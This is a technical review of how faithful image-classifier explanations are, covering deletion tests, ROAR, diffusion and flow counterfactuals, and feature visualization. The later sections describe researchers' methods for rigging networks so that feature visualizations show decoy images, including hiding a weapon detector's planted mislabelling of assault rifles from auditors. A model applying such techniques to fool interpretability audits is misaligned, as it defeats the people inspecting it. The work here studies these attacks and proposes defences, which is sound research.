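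In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) deliberately optimised the insertion curve. Their search finds nested masks, each keeping less of the image than the last, and averages them into one ranking. It had the highest insertion scores on every network they tested, but the maps were noisy fragments. The same search could also make a network predict the target class from an all-black picture.

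They then looked for the fault inside the network. Starting with the original photograph, they switched off channels (groups of neurons that respond to one pattern) in a late layer. At each step they chose the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, and they stopped when the probability had fallen below half its original value. They kept these channels off and measured the insertion score again. Their test statistic is

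$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}.$$

For the unrestricted search, $\rho$ was about 0.79 to 0.82. The masked pictures kept roughly 80% of their score when certain channels were removed, even though removing the same channels reduced the original photograph's probability by more than half. The network was therefore using other channels to reach the same prediction. A gradient filter similar to that of Wagner and colleagues made the score depend on the original channels again.

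A high $\rho$ is good evidence of a fault in the explanation, but a low $\rho$ doesn't rule one out, because a false pattern might activate the same channels that normally respond to a cat. The test also requires access to the network's internals.

### The choice of replacement

For most networks, a tester still has to replace the removed pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that replacements that hide the object well tend to produce stranger pictures. It also notes that the insertion curve begins with an unfamiliar picture, so the highest scores go to the maps that make the picture look familiar again in the fewest steps. These may not be the maps that best describe how the classifier treated the original.

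*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that results depend on the number of pixels in each removed block, and on whether the curve follows the probability of the predicted class or the correct one, as well as on the replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, uses two kinds of replacement and measures how much the choice affects the results. This is a sensible minimum, because a ranking that holds up under several replacements is less likely to depend on a quirk of one, though all of them may still produce unfamiliar pictures.

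### Retraining on the damaged images

If a network might do badly on altered images only because they are unfamiliar, one can train new networks on such images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that does this, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the new networks do badly, the removed pixels probably contained information about the class.

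Training a network on the altered images can greatly change the result of a deletion test. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, not from lost information.

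They also built artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

Three widely used attribution methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random ranking when tested with ROAR on photographs. Two methods that combine the attribution maps from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

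ROAR should be hard to fool with a pattern tied to one network's weights, because the new networks have different weights. But for the same reason, it doesn't directly test the network that the explanation describes. Suppose the original classifier relied on a copyright tag, and a map correctly ranked the tag first. A new network trained without the tag could learn to recognise smiles from the mouth and lose no accuracy, which would make the map look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of network and the problem of redundant information, and remove pixels in several stages to look for sudden drops in accuracy.

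The shape of the removed region can also leak information about the label. A new network may infer from a cat-shaped grey patch that the picture showed a cat, much as the position of the selected pixels gave away the label in the example of Qin and colleagues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a later test that uses more natural-looking replacements. This bias makes mask searches harder to evaluate, because smoothing is one of the main remedies for false evidence, and a smoother mask could score higher without describing the classifier any better.

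ROAR takes too much computation to be practical for many explanation searches. Hooker and colleagues created 540 damaged datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so a search that takes a minute per image would need nearly two and a half years on one machine to produce the maps for one dataset.

### Matching the test to the claim

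Tests can disagree even when they work as intended. Suppose a photograph shows two cats, and one mask selects the whole of one cat while another of the same size selects both faces. The whole-cat mask scores higher on a test of sufficiency, because keeping only that cat preserves the prediction perfectly and keeping only the faces preserves it less well. The face mask scores higher on a test of necessity, because deleting both faces ruins the prediction, whereas deleting one whole cat changes nothing while the other is still there.

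Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, so an auditor has to justify the choice of criterion by the explanation's purpose. Their main example is the US legal requirement that lenders state the principal reasons for refusing credit. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and find that the legal setting justifies some of the choices made in the procedure but does not settle others.

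Their analysis covers attribution maps and selected features, but the same reasoning helps with explanations found by search. A single query can prove the claim "this mask destroys the prediction". The claim "these pixels held the evidence for the cat" needs more evidence, such as a deletion test with several replacements and a check that the network's usual channels are involved. For the claim "the classifier responds to this feature in general", a surrogate can reveal that the result depends on quirks of one network's weights. A developer can use the absent-class test or, for edges, the hallucination score to check whether a search can produce evidence that was not in the input.

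None of these tests measures whether a person can see why the prediction changed. Bender and colleagues publish 16 randomly drawn faces with every attempt by every method, including the failures, so readers can judge this for themselves. They also propose a blinded study in which people would judge unfiltered counterfactuals from all the methods, but have not yet run it.

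## Do generative models keep counterfactual searches on visible changes?

A generative model trained on photographs of faces turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture of a face. A search that can change a photograph only through such a model should have to alter visible features, such as the smile or hair, to flip the classifier's decision, because the model seldom produces the faint patterns that make up an adversarial example. Many methods for image counterfactuals rely on this idea, which works well in some experiments and badly in others.

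### Searching a generator's codes

Suppose a generative model $g$ turns a code $z$ into an image $x = g(z)$, and a search changes $z$ to raise the classifier's score $f$. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. A gradient step of size $\eta$ in the code is $\eta J^{\top}\nabla f$, and it changes the image by about

$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla f.$$

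A step on the pixels changes the image by $\eta \nabla f$. A step on the generator's code changes it, to first order, by $\eta JJ^{\top} \nabla f$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. The factor $JJ^{\top}$ multiplies each part of the gradient by the square of how much the generator stretches the code in that direction.

If a classifier gives two-pixel images the score $x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$, and $x_2$ hardly varies among realistic images, a generator fitted to those images might set $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = 0.01\,z_2$. A gradient step on the pixels changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 1 to 0.8. A gradient step on the code $z$ changes them in the ratio 1 to 0.00008 (0.01² × 0.8), because the factor 0.01 applies once in the gradient and again when the generator maps the step back to pixels, so the search barely changes $x_2$.

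Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, a method by Dombrowski and colleagues, searches in this way with normalizing flows, which are exactly invertible generative networks. Invertibility gives every photograph a code from which the search can start, but it also gives codes to adversarial examples. In the toy example, $z_2 = 200$ gives $x_2 = 2$, and the search avoids that point only because it moves slowly in that direction.

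A generator gives this protection only if it shrinks the unwanted directions. Farid and colleagues ran a gradient search on the codes of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Their autoencoder is meant to rebuild images without visible loss, so its codes can probably hold faint patterns. The changes became more meaningful when they added a diffusion model that worked on the codes.

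### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. In training, an image $x_0$ receives random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a counterfactual, one adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph and lets the model remove it, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards another class.

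Noise alone wouldn't stop an adversarial pattern. In the earlier example of a weighted sum over 150,528 pixel values, invisible shifts of 1/255 moved the score by 5.9. Random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range is about 25 times larger at each pixel, but it typically moves the score by only 0.39 because its contributions mostly cancel. Removing the noise matters more, because it replaces fine detail with the kind found in training images, which doesn't include artificial speckle. If the speckle never reaches the classifier, it can't affect the score, and a gradient computed through the denoising steps won't steer the search toward adding it.

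Steering raises a difficulty of its own. An ordinary classifier has learned from clean images, so its gradient on a half-denoised one may produce nothing but an adversarial change. DiME therefore finishes the denoising at every step, computes the classifier's gradient on the clean result, and uses it to adjust the noisy image. With 50 steps this takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 denoising operations. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one go, by subtracting the network's current estimate of the noise:

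$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, put the resulting speed-up at roughly 20 times.

DVCE, a method by Augustin and colleagues, also uses a robust classifier, trained so that small changes to the input don't alter its prediction. Attacks on robust classifiers tend to produce changes that people can recognise. As Sevellec and colleagues describe it, DVCE compares the robust classifier's gradient with that of the classifier under study and, if the angle between them is too large, projects the robust gradient onto a cone around the other one. Suppose the cone has a half-angle of 30° and the gradients are 80° apart. The projection then turns the robust gradient by 50° and shortens it to cos 50°, or 64%, of its length. A small step in the new direction still raises the score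 of the classifier under study, as it would for any half-angle below 90°.

This requires a robust classifier trained on very similar data, and Farid and colleagues found that the helper influences the resulting pictures.

### Attacking through the denoiser

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, make the link with adversarial attacks explicit. Their method, ACE, runs a standard attack on the classifier with a denoiser placed in front of it. If $F_\tau$ adds noise up to step $\tau$ and removes it again, the attack looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

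$$L\big(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's error with respect to the desired class $y'$ and $d$ is the distance from the original $x$. The classifier's weights stay as they are. For small pictures of faces, the denoiser uses 5 of 50 noise steps, which removes fine patterns but preserves the face.

The denoiser may also change features irrelevant to the decision, such as the hairstyle in a search about smiling. ACE therefore marks the regions that changed most, restores the original photograph everywhere else, and runs the denoiser again to blend the two parts.

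An attacker can also exploit the denoiser. To save time, ACE uses a coarse denoiser with few steps during the search. Jeanneret and colleagues tried cleaning up the attack's results with all the steps instead, leaving out the stage that restores the original surroundings. For the smiling attribute, the share of successful flips fell from 99.8% to 93.4%. They had expected a drop because the search had optimised the images for the coarse denoiser. Some of the flips therefore depended on details of the denoiser as well as on the face.

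They also tested two of ACE's findings on real people. Many counterfactuals that turned "young" into "old" showed a frown, so they photographed a person before and after frowning, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones as a smile. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. These are single demonstrations, but nobody could have predicted either result from an invisible pattern.

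ACE did less well on ImageNet. Across three pairs of similar classes, it changed the classifier's prediction for between 47% and 97% of the images, depending on the pair and the distance measure. The rate was lowest for zebras and sorrel horses, where a convincing edit has to change the appearance of the whole animal.

### Keeping only the gradients that agree

LDCE, the method of Farid and colleagues, does without a robust helper. A diffusion model that can draw a named class already contains an estimate of what would make a picture look more like that class, which is the difference between its noise estimates with the class name ($\epsilon_c$) and without it ($\epsilon_{uc}$). At each position $i$ in the compressed image, LDCE measures the angle between this difference and the classifier's gradient:

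$$\alpha_i = \angle\big[(\nabla_{z_t} L)_i,\ (\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{uc})_i\big].$$

It keeps the gradient where the angle is at most a chosen threshold and sets it to zero elsewhere. The diffusion model therefore only filters the gradient and adds no class direction of its own.

On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the filter lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. The pictures became more realistic, with the FID, a distance between a group of generated images and real photographs, falling from 21.7 to 14.0. We would expect these results if about 15% of the attempts had succeeded only through adversarial changes, but they could also arise if the filter had blocked real evidence that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

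Better evidence comes from mistakes that LDCE helped to explain. When an ImageNet classifier mislabelled a young bald eagle, the counterfactual that corrected the label had a white head, which young birds lack. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. Farid and colleagues tested each suspected error on 50 new photographs, and the classifier mislabelled 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals.

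### Adversarial examples among realistic images

All these methods assume that a realistic change is a meaningful one. In 2025, Bender and colleagues objected that a classifier's score can also fluctuate from one realistic image to the next, in ways that have little to do with what the classifier generally responds to. A search for the smallest change will use such a fluctuation if one is available.

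Suppose that $u$ measures how broadly a person smiles, that every value of $u$ gives a realistic face, and that the classifier's score is

$$s(u) = u - 0.2 + 0.3\,\sin(20u).$$

A positive score means "smiling". A search that starts at $u = 0$ flips the decision at about 0.03, when the smile has hardly changed, but without the sine term it would flip at $u = 0.2$. The sine term can also trap a search. If the score starts at −1 instead of −0.2, a search that follows the gradient climbs to −0.62 at $u = 0.087$ and stops there, because the score is lower on either side. Averaging the score over one full period removes the sine term and solves both problems.

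SCE, Bender and colleagues' method, trains a smoother imitation of the classifier because averaging a real network's score over many images at every step would take too long. The imitation learns to match the original on adversarially altered images and on blends of two images, and it uses smoother activation functions. SCE then follows the imitation's gradient through a diffusion model until the original classifier changes its decision.

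Bender and colleagues compared SCE with three earlier methods. The table gives each method's non-adversarial rate, which is the share of counterfactuals flipping the classifier's prediction that also flip the prediction of a separately trained imitation of the classifier.

| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
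| Smiling with a planted tag, ResNet-18 | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| Smiling with a planted tag, vision transformer | 54.6% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 63.9% |
| Brightness of a square, ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 28.4% | 36.7% | 96.1% |
| Tumour in a tissue sample, ResNet-18 | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

ACE's 100% on the squares counts only the 3.4% of attempts that flipped the decision. For ordinary smiles, a diffusion model mostly kept the search on visible changes, and nine in ten of DiME's flips carried over. When the training photographs had a copyright tag, only about one in eight carried over. Drawing or erasing an entire tag may be harder for a search than finding a fluctuation in the score, but the table isn't enough to confirm that.

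Bender and colleagues removed the parts of SCE one at a time on the square task to see what each contributes. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4% and the flip rate from 100% to 48.5%, so only about a fifth of the attempts flipped both classifiers. This is strong evidence that the diffusion model suppresses adversarial changes, at least on simple pictures.

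The evidence for smoothing is less direct. Without smoothing, SCE flipped only 2% of the decisions, too few to give a useful non-adversarial rate. The search had evidently got stuck, as in the second version of the toy example. The low non-adversarial rates of DiME and FastDiME suggest that a diffusion model without smoothing lets many adversarial changes through, but those methods differ from SCE in other ways.

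### Editing without gradients

A year later, Bender and colleagues introduced DiDAE, which doesn't follow a gradient at all. A large pretrained network turns the photograph into a vector $z$, and DiDAE moves it along one direction $v$ from a prepared list:

$$z' = z + (c' - c)\,v.$$

$c$ is the photograph's position along that direction, and $c'$ is the lowest or highest position in a set of validation images. A simple linear approximation of the classifier determines which of the two to use. A diffusion model then generates the image for $z'$, reusing stored noise from the original so that pose and background stay much the same. DiDAE makes about 48 counterfactuals of the square pictures per second, while DiME, ACE and SCE each take at least 30 seconds to make one.

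The short list of directions leaves little room for adversarial changes. For the hair-colour task, the list had two directions, hair colour and sex, which Bender and colleagues derived from human labels. But DiDAE can then report only these two cues, even if the classifier also uses a third.

A longer list of directions again produces false leads. Bender and colleagues used a public list of 6,144 directions to study a classifier that told fireboats from lifeboats. They had selected its training images so that it would rely on jets of water. According to the linear imitation of the classifier, moving along the water-jet direction would flip 444 decisions, and moving along one labelled "hertfordshire" would flip 309. They then generated the edited images, ran the real classifier on them, and checked that each image had changed in the intended direction. After these checks, 92 flips remained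 for the water jet and 4 for "hertfordshire".

The next table compares SCE and DiDAE. The first two score columns give the share of photographs for which the counterfactual flipped the predictions of both the classifier and its imitation. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that further training on the counterfactuals removes.

| Task | Both flipped, SCE | Both flipped, DiDAE | Gain, SCE | Gain, DiDAE |
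|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 92.1% | 81.9% | 90.6% | 77.0% |
| Hair colour | 96.5% | 58.9% | 23.4% | 35.5% |
| Tumour in a tissue sample | 43.0% | 58.3% | 22.2% | 35.0% |

On hair colour, SCE was much better than DiDAE at flipping both the classifier and its imitation, but it repaired the classifier less. SCE often painted masks and textures onto faces, which flipped the imitation too but no longer looked like part of a real face. DiDAE usually changed the hair colour or the person's apparent sex, as a photo editor would, but the classifier used both cues, so changing one often failed to flip it.

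The masks are visible, so SCE at least avoided invisible changes. But a viewer can't tell from a painted texture which features the classifier uses in ordinary photographs. Bender and colleagues had viewed similar results more favourably in 2025. They reported that SCE could reduce the predicted smile in two ways, by covering the smile with heavy make-up or by outlining the face in black and leaving the smile unchanged, and presented this as a sign that SCE reveals several influential features.

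### The same methods with different scores

Both studies by Bender and colleagues include a hair-colour task on the same collection of celebrity photographs. The non-adversarial rates are far apart for every method except SCE:

| Method | Bender and colleagues, 2025 | Bender and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 64.1% | 19.9% |
| ACE | 80.4% | 32.7% |
| FastDiME | 52.3% | 28.5% |
| SCE | 97.8% | 96.5% |

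The researchers used different classifiers in 2025 and 2026. The first was a ResNet-18 pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on hair colour, and they mention no planted correlation. The second was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on photographs chosen so that sex predicted hair colour 98% of the time. They ran DiME, ACE and SCE only once in 2026, though chance alone is unlikely to explain drops of more than 40 percentage points.

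Either change to the classifier could be responsible. A network trained from scratch on less varied data may have more quirks that an imitation with different starting weights wouldn't share. The strong correlation could also matter. In the 2025 results on smiling, DiME's rate was 91.0% without the planted tag and 12.4% with it, an even larger drop than on hair colour. Whatever the cause, a non-adversarial rate depends on the classifier and its training data as well as the method.

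The researchers are also testing their own methods. SCE had the best non-adversarial rate on four of six tasks in the study that introduced it. In the study that introduced DiDAE, Bender and colleagues gave the most weight to gain, and DiDAE had the best gain on two of three tasks. They do report where SCE remains ahead, and they acknowledge that some of their other measures for faces favour DiDAE because those measures rely on the same human labels as DiDAE's list of directions.

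Settings can also make a large difference. In 2026, Bender and colleagues ran the older methods with their inventors' published settings. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied their own method, DiME, to larger pictures of faces, it flipped only 41% of the decisions with its default settings and 97% after they strengthened one term of the objective. FastDiME flipped just 16% when Sevellec and colleagues tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles, though it had reached 100% on smiling in the 2025 comparison. A low score for a competitor's method may therefore partly reflect poor tuning.

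### Moving images along a learned flow

Flow matching is a newer way to train generative models. A network learns a velocity for every point in a space and every time from 0 to 1, and following these velocities carries one collection of points onto another. Each training step draws a starting point $z_0$ and an end point $z_1$, picks a random point $(1-t)z_0 + tz_1$ on the line between them, and trains the network to predict $z_1 - z_0$ there.

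*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow from random noise to image codes, and gives the network the classifier's predicted class for each image as an extra input. Because the class is supplied separately, the noise only has to represent everything else, such as a digit's handwriting style. To turn a 4 into a 9, the method runs the flow backwards with the class set to 4, which removes much of what makes the image a 4, and then forwards with the class set to 9. It repeats this many times in small steps and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes.

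The classifier provides labels but no gradient, so the search can't match thousands of tiny changes to the signs of the classifier's weights. A person could even provide the labels instead. On handwritten digits, 98.7% of the counterfactuals received the intended label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search through the same generative model. Many of the digits from the gradient search didn't look like typical members of the new class.

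Avoiding gradients doesn't guarantee that a picture shows the new class. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on a fifth of a collection of galaxy photographs, then added counterfactuals to the training data under their new labels. A picture labelled "round galaxy" should have helped if it really showed one, but accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7%. They attribute the drop to pictures that had crossed the classifier's boundary between two classes but not the true one. When they continued each edit past the classifier's boundary, adding the resulting pictures raised accuracy to 82.4%.

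The longer edits make better training data, but they are not clearly better explanations. A counterfactual that stops where the classifier's prediction changes shows what it took to change that prediction, even if the classifier is wrong. The further an edit continues past that point, the more it shows what the class looks like in general.

Sevellec and colleagues train a flow directly from images of one class to images of another, without using noise. They pair each training image with a similar one from the other class, so their method, CounterFlow, learns to keep features such as the slant of a digit or the colour of a vehicle. In their tests, it flipped 99.6% of decisions on digits and 100% on the small photographs.

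Unlike LeapFactual, CounterFlow uses the gradient of an ordinary, non-robust classifier. Its training objective adds the classifier's error to the usual flow-matching error, which could train the flow to produce both the visible change and a pattern that fools the classifier. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues show, the classifier switches to the new class early, and the rest of the path makes the picture more convincing. They interpret these later changes as refinement within the new class. But an adversarial pattern added near the start could also cause the early switch, and the finished picture would look just as convincing. Testing the intermediate images on a separately trained classifier would help to show whether the switch came from a visible change or an adversarial pattern.

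## Can feature visualizations be trusted to show what a unit detects?

A feature visualization doesn't start from a photograph, so the search has even more freedom than in a mask or a counterfactual. The procedure, activation maximisation, is gradient ascent on one unit's activation $f$, starting from an image $x_0$ of random noise:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla f(x_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The unit may be a class score, a single neuron or a channel. After hundreds or thousands of steps, a person looks at the image to work out what the unit detects.

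Looking up the photographs that activate a unit most is easier than optimising an image to activate it, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation better separates the cause of a unit's response from things that merely accompany the cause. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will also show the rest of the face, whereas an optimised image needs to show only the eyes. However, optimisation may also find a pattern that has nothing to do with dogs.

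### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network assigns to a chosen class with high confidence, hoping that the images would be recognisable. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and used gradient ascent to increase the class probability. The network's confidence reached 99.99%, but people could make out little in the resulting images.

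They also used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It stores the best image so far for each class, randomly alters one of the stored images, and keeps the altered copy for any class where it beats the current best. When the algorithm altered pixels independently, the results looked like television static. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced static images for all ten handwritten digits, each of which a network classified as the intended digit with 99.99% confidence. The algorithm was less successful on ImageNet, where the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had reached 99%.

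Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repetition. The network's median confidence in the resulting pictures reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs. Many of the pictures contained a feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". Erasing some repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network adds up local details and makes little use of overall shape. A picture that people wouldn't recognize as a baseball can therefore still correctly show that the network relies on stitching to identify one.

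Some of these images are specific to one network. A second copy of the ImageNet network, with different initial weights, gave 64.4% of them the same top label. Between two networks of different designs, about one in five images got the same top label. Training a new ImageNet network to put fooling images in a separate class reduced the median confidence that evolved images could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. But this network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with such formulas in the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing style. For handwritten digits, even 15 rounds of such training did not help.

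### From noise to legible pictures

For units inside a network, an unconstrained search mostly produces high-frequency noise, in which brightness alternates over a few pixels. Olah and colleagues found that the noise still dominates after long runs, although some of what the unit detects also appears. They link the noise to adversarial examples and suspect that it comes partly from how networks process images. Many layers slide a small filter over the image two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers every second pixel in a row twice and the others once. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at the pixels covered twice, and each step of the search adds a faint checkerboard.

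One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, either with the total-variation penalty used in mask searches or by blurring the image after every step, but both methods also weaken genuine edges. Another is to transform the image randomly, like the jitter in mask searches. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had already combined several regularisers to make the pictures more recognisable. A third remedy is a learned image prior, such as a generative model. It gives the most photorealistic results, but a viewer can't tell what came from the unit and what came from the prior.

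The search can also use different coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, and in photographs the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues optimise the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. This slows the growth of fine detail, much as a generator's codes do in a counterfactual search. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

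A later method called MACO fixes the strength of every wave and lets the search change only the phases, which determine where the crests lie. This does not guarantee a natural-looking picture, because waves of natural strength with random phases add up to a cloudy texture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to visualise the neurons behind a prediction, therefore goes too far in claiming that it keeps the picture within the distribution of natural images. *VITAL* (2025) instead matches the distribution of a network's internal features to that of real images. In two user studies, people found its pictures easier to understand, but the paper notes that the field still lacks clearly defined measures of quality.

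Olah and colleagues place feature visualization methods on a spectrum according to how strongly they constrain the search. An unconstrained search finds adversarial examples. The strongest constraint limits the search to photographs from the dataset, which brings back the misleading correlations that optimisation was supposed to remove.

### Networks built to display the wrong picture

A legible picture may have nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks to prove this. In one example, a unit $A$ responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. The researchers took an existing feather unit $F$ and an existing doughnut unit $D$, and added a small classifier $E$ that returns 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a visualization run. They then set

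$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k),$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation. Suppose $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 8$. For a photograph, the first term is 0 and the second is 8, so $A$ equals $F$. During a visualization, the first term is 3 and the second is 0, so $A$ equals $D$, and the search climbs the gradient of the doughnut unit.

The classifier can easily tell images in a visualization run from photographs because they look different at every stage, and it was right on 99.49% of new images. The researchers added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, which let them swap the units' visualizations or replace them with arbitrary pictures such as the *Mona Lisa*. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

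They also found a way to do this without a classifier. Visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they added a term that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything seen in photographs. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy. With a lower threshold, it also worked on a robust classifier, whose accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

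### Changing a visualization without adding a circuit

An auditor who inspected either network's structure could find the added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, leave the structure alone and fine-tune the weights so that the search itself leads to a picture of their choice. Let $q$ be the current image and $q_t$ the target picture. They train the unit so that its gradient along the way is $\gamma(q_t - q)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. A gradient step then gives

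$$q_{k+1} = (1-\eta\gamma)\,q_k + \eta\gamma\,q_t,$$

so every step covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. If $\eta\gamma$ is 0.1, about half a percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. They impose this gradient only in a "tunnel" between the usual starting noise and the target, which lies away from natural images. A second term in the training objective keeps the network's responses to real images close to the original ones. The attacker has to know roughly where the search will start, but standard software makes that predictable.

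The proof that the search reaches the target covers only plain gradient ascent. In experiments, the attack also worked against visualizations made with random transformations, though less precisely. For example, Bareeva and colleagues altered a ResNet-50 so that the visualization of its "wolf spider" unit would show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The result had the dog's eyes and spots and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the target photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. Larger networks were easier to manipulate without losing accuracy. Among 16 networks trained on small pictures, accuracy fell by about 51 percentage points in the smallest and about 2 in the largest.

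The researchers' most worrying example is a weapon detector that they trained to label assault rifles as harmless. It is based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. An auditor could have discovered the mislabelling by visualizing CLIP's assault-rifle feature and tracing its effect on the decision. After the researchers manipulated the model to hide this, the visualization showed a penguin, although the feature still separated rifle pictures from others perfectly. The detector recognized 98.04% of other weapons, compared with 99.30% before the manipulation.

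As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the real photographs that activate the feature most. Their overlap scores imply that about 91 of the top 100 test images for the rifle feature were the same before and after the attack, and about 72 for the wolf-spider unit. None of the rifle feature's top 100 showed a penguin. An auditor wouldn't have the original network for comparison, but would notice that the penguin doesn't match the photographs. This check works only if the test images include rifles. It can also fail against an attacker who anticipates it. Bareeva and colleagues mention that Nanfack and colleagues have used fine-tuning to change which photographs activate a feature most.

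### What happens in ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues also tested visualizations of an unmodified GoogLeNet, using ten random classes and ten visualizations of each. If a picture made for the "cat" score shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. They computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images at each layer, and scaled it so that 1 is the average similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs from different classes.

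In roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0. In many of those layers, cat photographs were no more similar to a cat visualization than to photographs of pizza or aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third, as expected when a search maximises the final score.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same kind of object far more similarly than it processed a visualization and a photograph. But visualizations may be much less familiar to a network than any of these photographs.

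The test is somewhat unfair to visualizations. Photographs of one class often share a background as well as an object, so even a picture that isolated the decisive feature perfectly would score below 1. But that hardly explains a score near 0 in layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The result covers only class scores in one network, with one visualization method, so it may not hold for inner units or newer methods. A visualization can also pass the test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass but whose visualization shows realistic cows standing on grass.

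### How much a maximum reveals

A visualization approximates the input at which a unit's activation is highest, and researchers can search for the input at which it is lowest in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues asked how much an observer can learn about the unit from these two inputs. They assume that the unit is a function $f$ from images to activations, with pixel values and activations both between 0 and 1. The observer knows exactly where $f$ is lowest and highest, and its value at each point. The observer understands the unit if they can predict $f(x)$ for any new image $x$ from this information.

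Anyone can guess the midpoint between the two values and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem states that no method of prediction is guaranteed to do better. For any method $P$ and any function $f$ of a given type, there is another function $f'$ of the same type with the same lowest and highest points, for which

$$\max_x |f'(x) - P(x)| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

This holds for neural networks in general, for piecewise linear functions, and for functions that only rise or only fall. Unless the function is constant, the observer can't even be sure whether a new activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

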